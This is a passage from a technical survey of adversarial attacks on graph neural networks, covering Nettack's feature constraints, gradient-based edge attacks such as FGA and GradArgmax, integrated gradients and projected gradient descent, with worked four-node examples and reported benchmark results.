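Because Nettack fixes the rival class c, its score can slightly underrate a feature flip on the surrogate but cannot overrate it. If the flip makes another wrong class more likely than c, the true loss is higher than the score.

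Feature entries act independently, so an attacker who changes only words can find the best set of changes against the surrogate without a greedy search. For each wrong class, the attacker could rank all permitted flips by how much they raise the loss and apply the top Δ, then keep the class with the highest loss. On Cora this takes six rankings. The method fails if edge flips are also allowed, because each edge flip changes Â² and therefore the value of every feature flip.

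### Which words the attacker may add

The degree filter doesn't apply to words, so Zügner and colleagues use a separate rule for them. They considered preserving each word's overall frequency but rejected this as too weak. If two words that had never occurred together appeared in the same paper, the counts would barely change, yet a reader might notice. A proper statistical test would need a model of how all the words occur jointly, which is intractable, so they chose a fixed rule based on pairs.

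The rule always permits deletions, because deleting a word creates no new pair. For additions, it uses a graph of words in which an edge joins two words if at least one paper in the clean data contains both. Imagine picking one of paper u's original words at random and then moving to a random word linked to it. The attacker may add word i to u if the probability of arriving at i is high enough:

$$p(i\mid S_u)=\frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j\in S_u}\frac{E_{ij}}{d_j} \;>\; \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j\in S_u}\frac{1}{d_j}.$$

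$S_u$ is the set of words originally in u, $E_{ij}$ is one if i and j have occurred together, and $d_j$ is the number of words that j has occurred with. The factor $1/|S_u|$ cancels, so each original word j has a weight of $1/d_j$, and the original words that have occurred with i must have more than half of the total weight.

For example, suppose a paper contains three words that have occurred with 20, 50 and 1,000 others. Their weights are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.001, and half the total is 0.0355. A new word passes if it has occurred with only the first, but fails if it has occurred with only the other two, whose weights add up to 0.021. Words that appear alongside almost everything have little weight, so an attacker can't add a new word just because it has occurred with them.

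Zügner and colleagues list the ten words that Nettack changed most often in each of three Cora classes, with and without their constraints. The first three in each list are below, with the number of times each word originally occurred in the class.

| Class | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | probabilistic (25), probability (38), bayesian (28) | efforts (2), david (0), averages (2) |
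| Theory | driven (3), increase (8), heuristic (4) | designer (0), assist (0), disjunctive (7) |
| Probabilistic models | difference (2), solve (3), previously (12) | calls (1), chemical (0), unseen (1) |

"David" and "chemical" appear only when the rule is off. Neither occurred in its class before the attack, so the attack must have added them, and Zügner and colleagues regard both as easy to notice. For the neural-network papers, the ten words with the rule on had originally occurred 21.7 times each on average, compared with 4.0 times for the ten words with it off. Nettack still succeeded against the surrogate with both the rule and the degree filter on.

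Nettack's rule is less strict than its motivation suggests. It compares each new word only with the paper's original words, so an attacker can add two words that have never occurred together, as long as each passes by itself. It also treats a pair that occurred once the same as a pair that occurred a hundred times. Because the original words don't change during an attack, neither does the list of permitted words, and Nettack computes it only once.

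### Edges, words and both

Zügner and colleagues ran Nettack against the surrogate on their Cora data with edge flips only, feature flips only, and both, and plotted the average surrogate loss after each change. Edge flips raised the loss more than feature flips did. Combining them raised it most, and on average only about three changes were needed to cause a misclassification. Some targets withstood more changes, and the result applies to the surrogate, not a GCN.

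The four-node example shows why flipping an edge has more effect than flipping a feature. In the clean graph, t and a each have a weight of 0.5, and the margin is 1. Adding word i to t lowers the margin by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, whereas linking t to z lowers it by 0.629. The words of z and its neighbour y, which the new edge connects to t, account for 0.358 of this reduction. The other 0.271 comes from the degree normalization: the new edge reduces the combined weight of t and a from 1 to 0.729, so the words that support the correct label count for less. A feature flip changes one entry in one node and none of the weights. To match the edge, a single word in t would have to favour the rival class by 1.26, which is more than the lead that all of t's words give the correct class.

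Feature flips are still useful when the remaining edge flips are weak. Under GreatX's rule against isolating nodes, a direct attack on t with edges alone stalled at a margin of 0.090 and failed at any budget. If the attacker may also add word i to t, Nettack succeeds with three changes. It first links t to z (margin 0.371), then adds the word (0.060), then links t to y (−0.193). The last link also weakens the effect of the added word, because it reduces the weight of t from 0.389 to 0.354.

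Counting a word and an edge as one change each is also a choice that favours edge flips, because it ignores how hard each change is to make. Someone can rewrite twenty words on their own web page in a minute, but a mutual link requires another person's cooperation. Edge flips have more effect per change, but they are not necessarily the easier attack in practice.

### Feature variants in the 2026 benchmark

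Ngo and colleagues tested feature variants of five attacks against four undefended architectures on the three homophilous citation graphs. The attacks were Nettack, PR-BCD, SGA, FGA (which picks edges by their gradient) and PGD (which uses projected gradient descent). The table gives the misclassification rates among attacked nodes on a fixed GCN with Δ = 1, next to the rates for the ordinary edge attacks.

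| Graph | Nettack, edges | Nettack, feature variant | PR-BCD, edges | PR-BCD, feature variant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cora | 29.6% | 29.3% | 32.1% | 31.1% |
| Citeseer | 28.1% | 25.1% | 34.5% | 27.9% |
| PubMed | 33.7% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 30.1% |

On Cora, the average over all five attacks is 29.0% for edges and 29.1% for the feature variants. Ngo and colleagues don't state what one unit of Δ allows in these variants, or whether the attacks could also change edges. If they could, similar rates would be expected, because the attacks would often choose an edge anyway. The results therefore can't show how strong feature flips are by themselves. They also don't establish that flipping one word is as damaging as flipping one edge, which would contradict the comparison from 2018.

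These results are more useful for comparing the attacks. With a budget of five, Nettack's feature variant caused the fixed GCN to misclassify 63.3% of the targets on Cora, 59.2% on Citeseer and 58.9% on PubMed. Its average rank among the five attacks was 1.6 across the four architectures with fixed parameters, ahead of FGA at 2.8 and PR-BCD at 3.1. PR-BCD did best against the GCN on Cora and Citeseer, as it did with edges. The target's degree mattered far more than the choice of attack. Ngo and colleagues report an average success rate of 94.9% for low-degree targets and 11.9% for high-degree ones. These averages appear to include retrained models as well as fixed ones.

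### Continuous features

In many graphs, node features are real numbers rather than binary values that mark whether a word is present. In OGB-arXiv, for instance, each paper has a vector of 128 numbers derived from its text. Ngo and colleagues leave this graph out of their feature experiments and test only the three citation networks, whose features they describe as binary.

With continuous features, counting changes no longer limits the attacker much, since a single entry could move by any amount. The usual replacement is a limit on size. Write $w_i$ for $W_{ic}-W_{i c_{\mathrm{old}}}$, and suppose that the attacker may move each feature of node u by at most ρ. The best attack on the linear surrogate moves every feature by the full ρ in the direction of the sign of $w_i$, which raises the loss by

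$$\rho\,[\hat{A}^2]_{tu}\sum_i |w_i|.$$

If ρ instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, the best attack moves each feature in proportion to $w_i$, and the sum becomes $\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. With 128 features, every $w_i$ of size 0.05, and ρ = 0.1, the first limit allows a gain of 0.64 and the second a gain of 0.057, before multiplying by the weight of u. Two experiments with the same ρ can therefore allow gains that differ elevenfold. Under the first limit, the attack also gains far more than the 0.05 it would get by changing one feature by a full unit, because it can shift all 128 features at once.

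The search also becomes easier because, with the edges fixed, a GCN with ReLU is linear in X as long as no hidden value crosses zero. An attacker with the victim's parameters can therefore follow the gradient in small steps. In a GAT, the features also determine the attention weights, so even a small step can change how much each neighbour counts.

However, the attack may be harder to carry out. Someone who uploads a paper controls its text but not the 128 numbers computed from it, and there may be no readable text that produces the vector the attacker wants. The co-occurrence rule doesn't help here because it applies only to features that record whether a word is present.

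In *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, Wang, Li and Zhou (2022) discuss a 2020 black-box attack by Ma, Ding and Mei that perturbs continuous features using a greedy heuristic. They attack edges instead, citing the Nettack paper as evidence that feature changes are much less effective. But the Nettack comparison used binary word features, one flip at a time, on a linear surrogate, so it doesn't show how an edge flip compares with a small shift in all of a node's features.

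## Choosing edges by their gradient

Nettack can score each flip exactly because its surrogate is linear. An attacker who has the victim model's parameters can use gradients to score flips on that model directly. The attacker treats each entry of A as a real number instead of a zero or a one, and computes the derivative of the target's loss with respect to it. One backward pass, as used in training, gives this derivative for every pair of nodes.

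A positive derivative means that a little more weight on the edge would raise the loss, so the attacker considers adding the edge if it is absent. A negative derivative makes a present edge a candidate for deletion. The attacker ignores the other cases, since an edge that already exists cannot be added again. Both rules fit into one score,

$$S_{uv} = (1-2A_{uv})\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_t}{\partial A_{uv}},$$

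and the attacker flips the edge with the highest score.

### FGA and GradArgmax

Two attacks from 2018 work this way. *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced one of them, FGA. It trains a two-layer GCN on the clean graph and differentiates the target's cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class) with respect to A. An undirected edge occupies two entries of A, so FGA averages their derivatives. It flips the best edge, recomputes the gradient on the altered graph, and repeats until the budget Δ is used up. FGA can run as a direct attack, as an influencer attack (which Chen and colleagues call indirect), or with flips allowed between any pair of nodes.

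*Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced GradArgmax, along with a reinforcement-learning attack. In its general form, GradArgmax can add or delete any edge, because it assigns a coefficient to every pair of nodes, whether or not an edge joins them. This takes time and memory proportional to the square of the number of nodes. For OGB-arXiv, the gradient would have 29 billion entries and take up about 115 gigabytes in single precision.

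Storing only the existing edges avoids this, but the attack can then only delete edges, because it has no derivatives for absent ones. In *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2020) describe GradArgmax in this form and say it computes the gradient only once, then flips the top Δ edges. A direct attack with a budget equal to the target's degree therefore deletes all of the target's edges, so they used the dense version in their comparison.

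In their node-classification experiments, Dai and colleagues allowed the attacker to delete just one edge, within two steps of the target, so whether to recompute the gradient did not matter. They also tried every permitted deletion, which gives the best result that any attack could achieve. The GCN stayed fixed, and these were its accuracies on the test nodes:

| Graph | No attack | Random choice | GradArgmax | Best deletion |
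|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Citeseer | 71.6% | 67.6% | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| Cora | 81.0% | 78.5% | 71.3% | 70.7% |
| PubMed | 79.9% | 79.0% | 72.4% | 71.8% |
| Finance | 88.7% | 87.4% | 86.3% | 85.2% |

Choosing deletions by their gradient caused 93% to 95% of the possible loss in accuracy on the three citation graphs, and about two thirds on Finance, a graph of 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards. So the gradient is a good guide for ranking deletions against each other. The experiment doesn't show how well it ranks insertions, or insertions against deletions.

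### Why the gradient can mislead

A derivative describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, but flipping an edge changes an entry of the adjacency matrix from zero to one or from one to zero. *Projective Ranking-based GNN Evasion Attacks* (2022) objects that the gradient measures how sensitive the loss is to a modification, not the benefit of making it.

The four-node graph from the Nettack section shows how large the error can be. Its edges are t–a and y–z, the score differences are +1 for t and a and −1 for y and z, and the margin of t is 1. Suppose that the attacker adds the edge t–z with a weight w between zero and one. Then $\tilde d_t$ and $\tilde d_z$ are both 2 + w, while $\tilde d_a$ and $\tilde d_y$ remain 2. Row t of Â² becomes

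$$[\hat A^2]_{tt}=\frac{1}{2+w}\left(\frac{1}{2+w}+\frac12+\frac{w^2}{2+w}\right),\qquad [\hat A^2]_{ta}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(2+w)}}\left(\frac{1}{2+w}+\frac12\right),$$

$$[\hat A^2]_{tz}=\frac{2w}{(2+w)^2},\qquad [\hat A^2]_{ty}=\frac{w}{(2+w)\sqrt{2(2+w)}}.$$

The margin M(w) is the sum of the first two weights minus the sum of the last two. Differentiating each weight at w = 0 and assuming that the slope stays constant gives these predictions for the full edge:

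| | At w = 0 | Slope at w = 0 | Predicted at w = 1 | True at w = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weight of t | 0.500 | −0.375 | 0.125 | 0.389 |
| Weight of a | 0.500 | −0.250 | 0.250 | 0.340 |
| Weight of z | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.222 |
| Weight of y | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.136 |
| Margin of t | 1.000 | −1.375 | −0.375 | 0.371 |

One flip reduces the margin by less than half the amount predicted from the gradient. The predicted reduction would have been enough to make the surrogate mislabel t, but the margin stays well above zero.

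The new routes to z and y contribute −0.5 and −0.25 to the slope of −1.375. The other −0.625 comes from degree normalization, because the extra edge raises $\tilde d_t$ and so shrinks the weights of t and a. Both effects slow as w grows, because the rising degrees also reduce the weights of z and y, and each further increase in degree matters less than the last. The slope of the margin goes from −1.375 at w = 0 to −0.549 at w = 0.5 and −0.226 at w = 1. The gradient at w = 0 also omits the route from t to z and back. The weight of this route grows with w², so its derivative at zero is zero, but it adds 0.111 to the weight of t at w = 1.

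*DeepInsight* (Zhu, Shan and colleagues, 2021) derives that GradArgmax's gradient for an edge between nodes i and j is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_i\tilde d_j}$, and concludes that the attack favours nodes with few edges. The derivation leaves out the change in the degrees, which accounts for 45% of the slope in this example. The conclusion is still plausible, because that part is also larger when degrees are low. But this suggests that the gradient is least reliable for the edges it tends to choose, since adding one edge raises d̃ from 2 to 3 for a node with a single neighbour, but only from 101 to 102 for a node with a hundred.

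#### Choosing the wrong flip

An overestimate does no harm if it is the same for every candidate, because the attacker only needs the ranking. In the first round, the gradient does choose correctly: t–z and t–y tie for first place, as they do for Nettack, and the deletion of t–a has a slope of zero. In the second round, after t–z is in place, it does not:

| Second flip | Predicted margin | True margin |
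|---|---:|---:|
| Insert t–y | −0.274 | 0.090 |
| Delete t–a | 0.140 | −0.090 |

An attacker who follows the gradient inserts t–y and fails with a budget of two, whereas Nettack deletes t–a and succeeds. Recomputing the gradient after the first flip, as FGA does, doesn't help in this example. The margin changes steeply near weight zero and slowly near weight one, so the gradient overestimates the effect of the insertion and underestimates that of the deletion. A real GCN may not behave like this, but the example shows that the errors for insertions and deletions can be in opposite directions, which the experiment with deletions alone would not reveal.

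Zügner and colleagues checked the estimate on real data by plotting the gradient for entries of A against the actual change in loss. The two often differed considerably. In some plots they even had opposite signs, so an attacker who followed the gradient would have made flips that helped the target.

### How much the error costs

To compare attacks, Zügner and colleagues adapted the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) to edges. FGSM was designed for images and moves every pixel slightly in the direction of the sign of its gradient. They also included a random attack that links the target to nodes of other classes. All three attacks were direct, with a budget of the target's degree plus two. The table gives the share of targets that a GCN still labelled correctly. These are poisoning results because Zügner and colleagues retrained the GCN on each altered graph.

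| Graph | Clean | Nettack | FGSM | Random insertion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cora-ML | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| Citeseer | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Polblogs | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

On the two citation graphs, the attacker loses little by using the gradient, at least with such a large budget. But on Polblogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs with 16,714 links, FGSM did worse than random insertion. An average blog there has about 27 links, so the average budget would be about 29 flips. Zügner and colleagues don't say whether they recomputed the gradient after each flip. If they didn't, the later flips relied on a gradient computed for a graph that had since changed a great deal, which might explain part of the failure.

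Chen and colleagues found the opposite order. They allowed up to 20 flips per target and also retrained the GCN. The last two columns give the average number of flips needed, with each failure counted as 20.

| Graph | Success, direct FGA | Success, Nettack | Flips, direct FGA | Flips, Nettack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cora | 100% | 92.9% | 3.2 | 6.1 |
| Citeseer | 100% | 87.5% | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| Polblogs | 85.7% | 83.0% | 8.8 | 11.9 |

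FGA had two advantages in this comparison. It took its gradient from a GCN with the ReLU, the same architecture as the victim, and it did not have to satisfy Nettack's filter on the degree distribution. The two studies therefore don't isolate the effect of the linear estimate, and in each study the method it proposed performed best. The Polblogs results are hard to reconcile, but they suggest that gradient attacks don't inherently perform poorly on that dataset.

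Chen and colleagues also found that FGA needed 2.5 flips on average when it could flip any edge in Cora, compared with 3.2 for a direct attack. An indirect attack, which could not flip the target's own edges, needed 6.8 flips and succeeded for 88.3% of targets on Cora, but only 25.5% on Polblogs. Speed is another reason to use the gradient. On Cora, direct FGA ran considerably faster than Nettack, and both took time proportional to the number of flips.

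### Averaging the gradient along a path

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, proposed a repair based on integrated gradients, a method for explaining the predictions of neural networks. Instead of one derivative at the current value, it uses the average derivative along a path between two values. For a single edge this removes the error completely, because the slopes between zero and one add up to the total change:

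$$\int_0^1 M'(w)\,dw = M(1)-M(0).$$

For the edge t–z, the integral is −0.629, which gives the true margin of 0.371. A computer approximates the integral by averaging the slope at m points, w = 1/m, 2/m, …, 1. The predicted margin is 0.503 with four points and 0.399 with 20.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a ReLU, where a plain gradient can underestimate a change. ReLU(x) rises by one as x goes from zero to one, but software usually gives a gradient of zero at x = 0. An attacker who relied on this gradient would miss a useful flip, but could find it by averaging the gradient along the path from zero to one.

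Using a separate path for every edge would be pointless, however, because each candidate would need m gradient computations, while a single run of the model on the altered graph gives the exact answer. Wu and colleagues therefore change all the entries together. Their path for deletions goes from a matrix of zeros to the actual A, and their path for insertions starts from a matrix of ones. Each path gives scores for all its candidates with m gradient computations.

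The saving makes the scores less exact, because the slope for one edge now depends on the weights of all the other edges along the path. In the four-node graph, a path starting from the graph with every pair joined gives t–z a score of −0.351 and a predicted margin of 0.649. This underestimates the effect of t–z, because the other edges dilute it for most of the path. The error of 0.278 is still much smaller than the plain gradient's error of 0.746.

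Two paths with 20 points each take 40 gradient computations, compared with five for FGA with a budget of five flips. Wu and colleagues use more points for targets with low margins, increasing m until the results are stable. To limit computation, they score all flips once, sort them and work down the list. These scores fix the error in single flips but ignore how one flip changes the value of the next, which FGA accounts for by recomputing the gradient after each flip. The path for insertions also passes through graphs in which every pair of nodes has some weight, so the attacker can't use sparse storage.

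Wu and colleagues tested the repair on JSMA, an attack that uses gradients of the model's class scores instead of its loss. They attacked 100 random nodes in each graph and retrained the model. With plain gradients, 4% of the nodes in Cora-ML, 6% in Citeseer and 4% in Polblogs kept their correct labels. With integrated gradients, the figures were 0%, 1% and 1%. The improvement is consistent but small, at three to five nodes per graph, because plain gradients already caused nearly all the targets to be misclassified. In a separate test with 40 targets per graph, FGSM and Nettack performed equally well, each leaving one target correctly classified in Cora-ML and one in Citeseer.

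The evidence on a fixed GCN comes from a single example. Wu and colleagues removed the edges around one target one at a time, recorded how the prediction changed, and compared these true effects with the estimates from the plain gradient and from integrated gradients. Most edges had almost no effect, but the plain gradient assigned some importance to nearly all of them. Integrated gradients with 20 points closely matched the true effects. This supports using integrated gradients to score deletions, but insertions, where the shared path has to start from a fully connected graph, are harder.

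## Projected gradient descent on a relaxed adjacency matrix

Nettack and FGA make one flip at a time. In *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) proposed adjusting every possible flip at once. Their attack represents each flip as a number between zero and one, uses gradient descent to search for the most damaging combination, and converts the result into whole flips only at the end. It is called projected gradient descent (PGD) because, after each gradient step, a projection moves the solution to the nearest point within the budget. The attack is global, but a small change makes it local.

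### Flips as fractions

Xu and colleagues write the altered graph as

$$A' = A + C\circ S,\qquad C=\bar A-A,\qquad \bar A=\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top-I-A.$$

Here $\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ is a matrix of ones, so Ā has a one for every pair of different nodes with no edge between them. C is therefore +1 for an absent edge, −1 for an existing edge and 0 on the diagonal. S is a symmetric matrix with a one for each pair that the attacker flips. It is unrelated to the gradient score $S_{uv}$ of the previous section. The symbol ∘ denotes entrywise multiplication, so setting an entry of S to one adds the edge if it is absent and deletes it if it is present.

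Each pair occupies two entries of S, so the attacker lists it once in a vector s, which has 3,665,278 entries for Cora. With the model's parameters fixed, the problem is

$$\min_s\; f(s)=\sum_i f_i(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j s_j\le\Delta,\qquad s_j\in\{0,1\}.$$

The loss $f_i$ falls as the model's prediction for node i gets worse. Xu and colleagues tried two versions, the negative cross-entropy and the Carlini-Wagner loss, which is the classification margin with a lower limit.

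The relaxation allows $s_j$ to take any value in $[0,1]$, instead of only 0 or 1. If $s_j$ is 0.3, an absent edge gets a weight of 0.3 and an existing edge keeps a weight of 0.7. A GCN can run on such a graph without modification, because the formula for Â also works with fractional weights and degrees.

The attacker now takes a gradient step,

$$a = s-\eta_t\,\nabla f(s),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the step size at step t. Apart from a constant factor, the movement of each entry is the score that FGA uses to rank flips. PGD shifts every entry in proportion to its score, recomputes the gradient, and can later lower an entry that it raised earlier. Xu and colleagues take 200 steps with $\eta_t=200/\sqrt t$. If the derivative for some entry is −0.001, the first step raises that entry by 0.2 and the last by 0.014.

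### Projecting back onto the budget

A gradient step can push entries below zero or above one, and it can push their sum above Δ. The projection finds the closest vector to a that satisfies both constraints:

$$\min_s\ \tfrac12\sum_j(s_j-a_j)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le s_j\le1,\quad \sum_j s_j\le\Delta.$$

A Lagrange multiplier μ ≥ 0 deals with the budget. It acts as a price for each unit of s and turns the objective into

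$$\sum_j\Big(\tfrac12(s_j-a_j)^2+\mu s_j\Big)-\mu\Delta.$$

For a given μ, this splits into a separate problem for each entry. The derivative with respect to $s_j$ is $s_j-a_j+\mu$, which is zero at $s_j=a_j-\mu$. If that value lies outside the range from zero to one, the nearer end of the range is best, because the objective is a parabola in $s_j$. The solution is therefore

$$s_j=\mathrm{clip}(a_j-\mu),$$

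where clip replaces negative values with zero and values above one with one. The same amount μ comes off every entry.

If the clipped entries of a sum to at most Δ, then μ is zero. Otherwise, μ is just large enough to make the sum equal Δ. The sum falls continuously as μ grows and reaches zero when μ equals the largest entry of a, so a suitable value always exists. Bisection finds it by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

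Suppose that a = (0.9, 0.6, 0.3, −0.1) and Δ = 1. Clipping alone gives a sum of 1.8, which is too large. Since μ lies between 0 and 0.9, the attacker first tries the midpoint, 0.45. The sum is then 0.6, so μ must be smaller. The next midpoint, 0.225, gives 1.125, so μ must be larger. Further halvings converge to μ ≈ 0.267. This example is small enough to solve directly, because three entries stay positive and 1.8 − 3μ = 1 gives the same μ. The projection is approximately (0.633, 0.333, 0.033, 0).

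Xu and colleagues search for μ between min(a) − 1 and max(a), an interval of length 2 here, so 11 halvings determine it to within 0.001. Each halving only requires subtracting, clipping and summing the entries, which takes little computation compared with computing a gradient.

Dividing the clipped entries by 1.8 would also meet the budget, giving (0.5, 0.333, 0.167, 0). That point is further from a and keeps much more weight on the third flip. Subtracting a common amount removes weak candidates sooner and leaves more of the budget for strong ones.

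### Drawing a binary graph

After the last step, the entries are still fractions, but the attacker must either flip an edge or leave it unchanged. Xu and colleagues treat each entry as the probability of making that flip. They sample 20 random graphs, discard those that exceed the budget, run the model on the rest, and keep the most damaging one. Taking the Δ largest entries would give only one candidate, whereas sampling gives up to 20.

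The projection limits the sum of the probabilities, which is the average number of flips in a draw. A particular draw may contain more. For the vector (0.633, 0.333, 0.033, 0), the probabilities are:

- No flips: 0.367 × 0.667 × 0.967 = 0.236.
- Exactly one flip: 0.408 for the first alone, 0.118 for the second alone and 0.008 for the third alone, or 0.534 in total.
- Two or three flips: the remaining 0.229.

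With Δ = 1, a draw therefore stays within budget about 77% of the time, but nearly a third of those draws are useless because they contain no flips. Twenty draws will almost certainly include one with only the first flip, and there is a 92% chance that they include one with only the second. The chance for the third is only 15%, so the attacker would probably never test that flip alone, even if it were the best choice.

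Larger budgets don't make it much harder to find a permitted draw. If the probabilities sum to Δ, the median number of flips is also Δ, so at least half of all draws are within budget. The chance that all 20 draws exceed it is below one in a million. But permitted draws often leave some of the budget unused. With a budget of 271 flips, or 5% of Cora's edges, the standard deviation of the number of flips can reach about 16.

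### From a global attack to a local one

To attack a single node t, the attacker allows nonzero entries of S only for pairs that include t, and counts only the loss at t. On Cora, this reduces the number of variables from 3,665,278 to 2,707. The gradient step, projection and sampling stay the same. Xu and colleagues state the restriction as $S_{i,\cdot}=0$ for every node i that is not a target. Taken literally, this would also rule out the target's own flips, because S is symmetric and each flip also appears in the other node's row. The restriction makes sense if it sets $S_{ij}=0$ only when neither i nor j is a target.

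The four-node graph from the earlier sections shows how the local attack works. Its edges are t–a and y–z, the margin of t on the linear surrogate is 1, and the budget is two flips. The three variables are the deletion of t–a and the insertions of t–y and t–z. Suppose the attacker starts from zero, uses a constant step size of 1, and minimizes the margin.

| | Delete t–a | Insert t–y | Insert t–z | Margin of t |
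|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| After step 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.090 |
| After step 2 | 0.111 | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.071 |
| At convergence | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.231 |

At the start, only the insertions have a nonzero slope, so the first step sets both of their weights to 1. This is the losing pair from the previous section, but PGD continues. The slope is now −0.241 for the deletion and only −0.075 for each insertion. The gradient step gives weights of (0.241, 1.075, 1.075), and the projection subtracts 0.130 from each. Weight keeps moving from the insertions to the deletion, and within ten steps the attack settles on a weight of 1 for deleting t–a and 0.5 for each insertion.

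A real graph can't contain half an edge, so the attacker draws whole flips at random from the relaxed solution. A quarter of draws contain only the deletion of t–a, which leaves the margin at 1. Another quarter contain all three flips and exceed the budget. The remaining half contain the deletion and one insertion, which is the best pair and gives a margin of −0.090. Nettack also found this pair. Twenty draws will almost certainly include it at least once.

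The attack succeeds, but by less than the relaxed margin of −0.231 indicated. The difference between the relaxed solution and the best graph within budget is the relaxation gap. It does not change the outcome here because both margins are negative. If t started with a slightly larger lead, the relaxed margin could be negative while every permitted graph left t correctly labelled. The attacker would discover this only after sampling.

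### Results on a fixed GCN

Xu and colleagues tested the global attack on a GCN with fixed parameters. They trained the model on 140 labelled nodes in Cora and 120 in Citeseer, measured misclassification on 1,000 test nodes, and repeated each experiment on five data splits. The budget was 5% of the number of edges. The table gives the share of test nodes misclassified.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer |
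|---|---:|---:|
| None | 18.2% | 28.9% |
| DICE | 18.9% | 29.8% |
| Meta-Self | 22.7% | 31.2% |
| Greedy | 25.2% | 34.6% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| PGD, Carlini-Wagner | 27.8% | 37.1% |

DICE deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them, without using the model. Meta-Self is a poisoning attack that chooses its flips for a model that will be retrained, which puts it at a disadvantage here. The greedy attack is Meta-Self without the retraining, so it is the fairest comparison for PGD. On Cora, the greedy attack raised misclassification by 7.0 percentage points, and PGD raised it by 9.8. On Citeseer, the increases were 5.7 points for the greedy attack and 8.2 for PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss. The standard deviations were at most 0.5 points, so chance differences between splits are unlikely to explain PGD's advantage.

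With the same budget, DICE raised misclassification by less than one percentage point on either graph. Linking nodes of different classes is therefore not enough; the attacker also has to choose which ones to link.

Xu and colleagues also designed a min-max version of PGD for a victim that retrains during the attack. Against the fixed GCN, it caused less damage than standard PGD, with misclassification rates of at most 26.4% on Cora and 34.7% on Citeseer.

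It is unclear whether the misclassification rates in the table are measured against true or predicted labels. Xu and colleagues say that, to match the Meta-Self evaluation, they used labels predicted by an independent model instead of the true labels. But their clean misclassification rates are close to the ordinary error rates of the GCN that Dai and colleagues attacked, which were 19.0% on Cora and 28.4% on Citeseer. This suggests that the rates in the table refer to true labels, and that Xu and colleagues used the predicted labels only to guide the attack.

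Larger budgets brought diminishing returns. With the cross-entropy loss on Cora, misclassification was 27.9% with a budget of 5% of edges, 32.7% with 10%, 36.7% with 15% and 40.2% with 20%. The first 5% raised misclassification more than the next 10% did, as one would expect if the attack first changes the predicted labels of nodes with small margins.

#### A shared budget

These rates look low beside the near-total success of Nettack, but the two are not comparable. Nettack had a separate budget for each target, whereas all the nodes in this experiment share one. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, ran PGD both ways against a fixed GCN on Cora-ML, with these accuracies:

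| Local budget, share of target's degree | Accuracy on targets | Global budget, share of all edges | Accuracy on test nodes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 82.7% | 0% | 85.0% |
| 20% | 40.7% | 5% | 75.3% |
| 50% | 12.0% | 10% | 69.6% |
| 100% | 2.7% | 20% | 60.9% |
| 150% | 0.0% | 30% | 54.2% |
| 200% | 0.0% | 40% | 48.4% |

The global attack with a 5% budget lowers accuracy by 9.7 points, almost the same as the 9.8 points that Xu and colleagues found on Cora. The local attack with a budget of half the target's degree lowers it by about 71 points. The local figures are less precise, with a spread of about 10 points at a budget of 20%, but the gap between the local and global results is far larger than this spread.

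Much of it comes from how the percentages work. Every edge adds one to the degree of two nodes, so if each node had its own budget of 20% of its degree, the budgets would add up to 40% of the edges. At a global budget of 40%, accuracy is 48.4%, not far from the 40.7% in the local test. The conversion is rough because the tests use different nodes and a global attacker can move flips from hard nodes to easy ones.

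A small global budget can still allow drastic changes around particular nodes. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* reports that, even for moderate global budgets, most successfully attacked nodes had more flips than their original degree. It gives a 5% budget on Cora-ML as 798 changes, in a graph where most nodes have fewer than three edges. That figure seems to count each edge twice, since 5% of the graph's 7,981 edges is 399, but even 399 flips could replace all the neighbours of many such nodes. Dividing the budget by the number of misclassified nodes therefore doesn't show how many flips a typical node withstands.

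Adding a limit for each node would prevent this concentration, but it makes the projection much harder. Instead of one price μ, there would be an extra price for every node, and the entry for nodes u and v would become

$$s_{uv}=\mathrm{clip}(a_{uv}-\mu-\nu_u-\nu_v).$$

Changing $\nu_u$ affects all of u's possible edges, and therefore how much of their budgets the nodes at the other ends use, so bisection on a single number no longer works. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* replaces the exact projection with a greedy pass that takes the entries in descending order and accepts each one as long as the global budget and the budgets of both nodes allow it.

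Under global attacks, the edges eventually stop being useful to the model. In the experiments by Hou and colleagues, a network that used only each node's own features reached 65.0% accuracy. The GCN was still ahead of it at a budget of 10% but had fallen behind at 20%, so an operator facing larger attacks would do better to discard the graph.

### Joint optimization against greedy search

Because PGD gives weight to many flips before choosing any, it can find combinations that greedy search misses. In the earlier three-class example, Nettack failed with two flips because it started with t–p, which brings t closer to class 2. Linking t to both q and r, which lean strongly towards class 3, would have succeeded.

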